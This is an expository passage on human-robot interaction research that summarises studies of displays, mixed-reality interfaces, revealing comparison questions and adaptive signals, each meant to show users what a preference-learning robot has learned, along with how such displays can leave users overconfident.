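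The sparse visual display drew a box around the most probable object, and the rich one drew boxes around all the candidates and gave a confidence score for each. The sparse spoken version named an object when the robot's guess changed, and the rich one read out the confidence for every object above 40%. After each task, people chose their favourite version.

| Favourite version | Putting groceries on shelves | Sorting recycling from a cluttered table |
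|---|---|---|
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick without assistance | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence numbers while shelving but did not look at them while sorting. The researchers conclude that the extra detail was helpful in a simple scene and overwhelming in a cluttered one. Clutter is a plausible explanation, but there were only two tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the result.

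All four displays significantly increased the share of time the robot's guess matched the user's goal, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The robot guessed the same way throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered once they knew its guess. The guess also changed less often, which the researchers interpret as fewer corrections by the user. Only the sparse visual display significantly increased trust, and only in the sorting task, where average trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

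A robot that learns preferences might have a sparse display that reads "keeping away from the laptop", or a rich one that lists every feature with a range of possible weights. The case for detail may be stronger here than in joystick control, because a wrong weight could affect the robot's behaviour for weeks before anyone notices, whereas someone with a joystick can overrule a wrong guess within seconds.

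### The workload of a headset

*Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (Willibald, Martensen and colleagues, 2025) found in two studies of 20 people each that a display can improve understanding and still make teaching harder. To show a robot which part of an object to sand, participants marked points by moving the sanding tool over the object or by selecting them on a device. The system fitted a surface to the points and highlighted the area it had inferred, and participants could add points until the area was right.

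In the first study, people marked the top of a box using four versions of the system with a headset and one with no display. They understood what the system had learned significantly better with every headset version than with no display, but three of the four were significantly more mentally demanding. People found it hard to take in a constantly changing image through the headset's narrow field of view. The comparison slightly favored the version with no display, because people using it could not edit the result and so had one fewer step.

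The second study added a tablet and a projector that cast the highlighted area onto the object, this time a chair. People who marked the points on the tablet understood the system better than those with no display, and their mental demand was about as low. This version also had the lowest overall workload of the five tested.

Even with a tablet and projector in place of the headset, mental demand was significantly higher than with no display when people marked the points by guiding the robot and used the tablet and projector only for feedback and editing. The tablet may have worked well partly because people could mark an area and check it on the same device. A user who guides a robot's arm and then checks a tablet might lose that advantage.

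### Questions that show what the robot knows

When a robot asks the user to compare motions, those motions give the user an impression of what it has learned, even if its designer didn't intend this. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid the laptop but still needs to learn how high to carry the cup. If it offers a low path around the laptop and a high path over it, the user may conclude that it has learned nothing about the laptop.

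Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, therefore choose questions with this score:

score = information gain + λ × (probability the user assigns to what the robot has actually learned)

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping the user informed. To calculate the second term, the robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble its plans. The user infers that the robot is unsure about any feature that differs between the two motions and has settled any feature that stays the same.

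The robot summarises its plans by the average and spread (standard deviation) of each feature, and does the same for the two motions in the question. The closer the two summaries are, the better the match:

match = exp(−squared distance between the summaries)

In the table, both features run from 0 to 1, and each cell gives the average followed by the spread.

| | Distance from the laptop | Height | Match |
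|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's current plans | 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | |
| Low path around the laptop or high path over it | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Lower or higher path, both around the laptop | 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 |

Both questions ask about height, but only the second shows that the robot has learned about the laptop. The robot multiplies together the matches for its last few questions, since people can infer more from a series of questions than from one. As the robot learns, each answer gives it less new information, so the second term matters more and the questions become more like the motions it would perform.

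In simulations, the robot learned about as fast with this method as it did when choosing questions by information gain alone. Simulated users found out no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen by information gain alone than from random ones. However, the simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the robot assumed they would.

Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm three tasks with each method, answering eight questions per task. They found the combined method's questions significantly easier to answer and more revealing. They rated the final motions about equally, although ten people are too few to rule out a difference.

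In another study with ten new people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions with the combined method, participants recognised that the robot had learned the right shelf and position but not the right cup. With information gain alone, the same people were unsure about all three. A robot that already asks for comparisons can use the combined method to keep the user informed without an extra device or extra questions.

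### Signals that adapt to the user

Some signals have no agreed meaning. One user might think a bright light means the robot is confident, while another might take it as a warning. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, by Christie, Nemlekar and Losey, presents an interface that learns how each person interprets its signals. It adjusts the signals so that the person's actions depend as closely as possible on the information the robot is trying to convey. It also favours opposite signals for opposite messages, because people tend to expect that.

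Fifteen people used coloured bars to find a hidden treasure and to pass an autonomous car whose driving style they didn't know. They did better with this interface than with two alternatives, including one that adapted without favouring opposite signals. The driving result was only borderline significant. People also rated this interface's signals as significantly more consistent in the treasure task, but no other rating differed significantly.

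The bars conveyed a location or a driving style, not a learned preference. Signaling would be harder for a robot that is still learning, because its message changes while the user is working out what the signals mean. The robot could check whether the user had understood a signal by watching what the user taught next. For example, if a light meant "unsure about height" and the user then corrected the height, the user had probably understood.

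### When a display makes the user overconfident

When a robot shows its guess without showing how confident it is, users may think it has learned more than it has. In the online study by Huang and colleagues, some people saw the character move towards its guess at the same speed however confident it was. They tended to overestimate how well it had learned the outer-ring rule. In the coffee example, a robot that doesn't know whether the user is cautious or hurried would still have to look one way or the other. Half the time it would be right by luck, and the user might then stop teaching it.

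A confidence signal can also mislead. The green spheres in the chair study meant only that the networks agreed. All of them had learned from the same corrections, so they could all make the same mistake.

A user's understanding of what the robot has learned can also go out of date if someone else in the household teaches it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) simulates this with a second teacher whose lessons the participant cannot see. In some conditions, the robot states in words what it now believes, and participants must restate it by completing the sentence "The robot believes ..." before they can continue. This makes the message harder to skim, but few people would want to do it every day at home.

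A missing feature is the hardest error to display, because the robot may still be confident about the features it has. The people teaching the character that had no feature for shape discovered this limitation because it kept guessing wrong about outer-ring objects. A display is therefore safer if it includes predictions the user can check in situations they choose.
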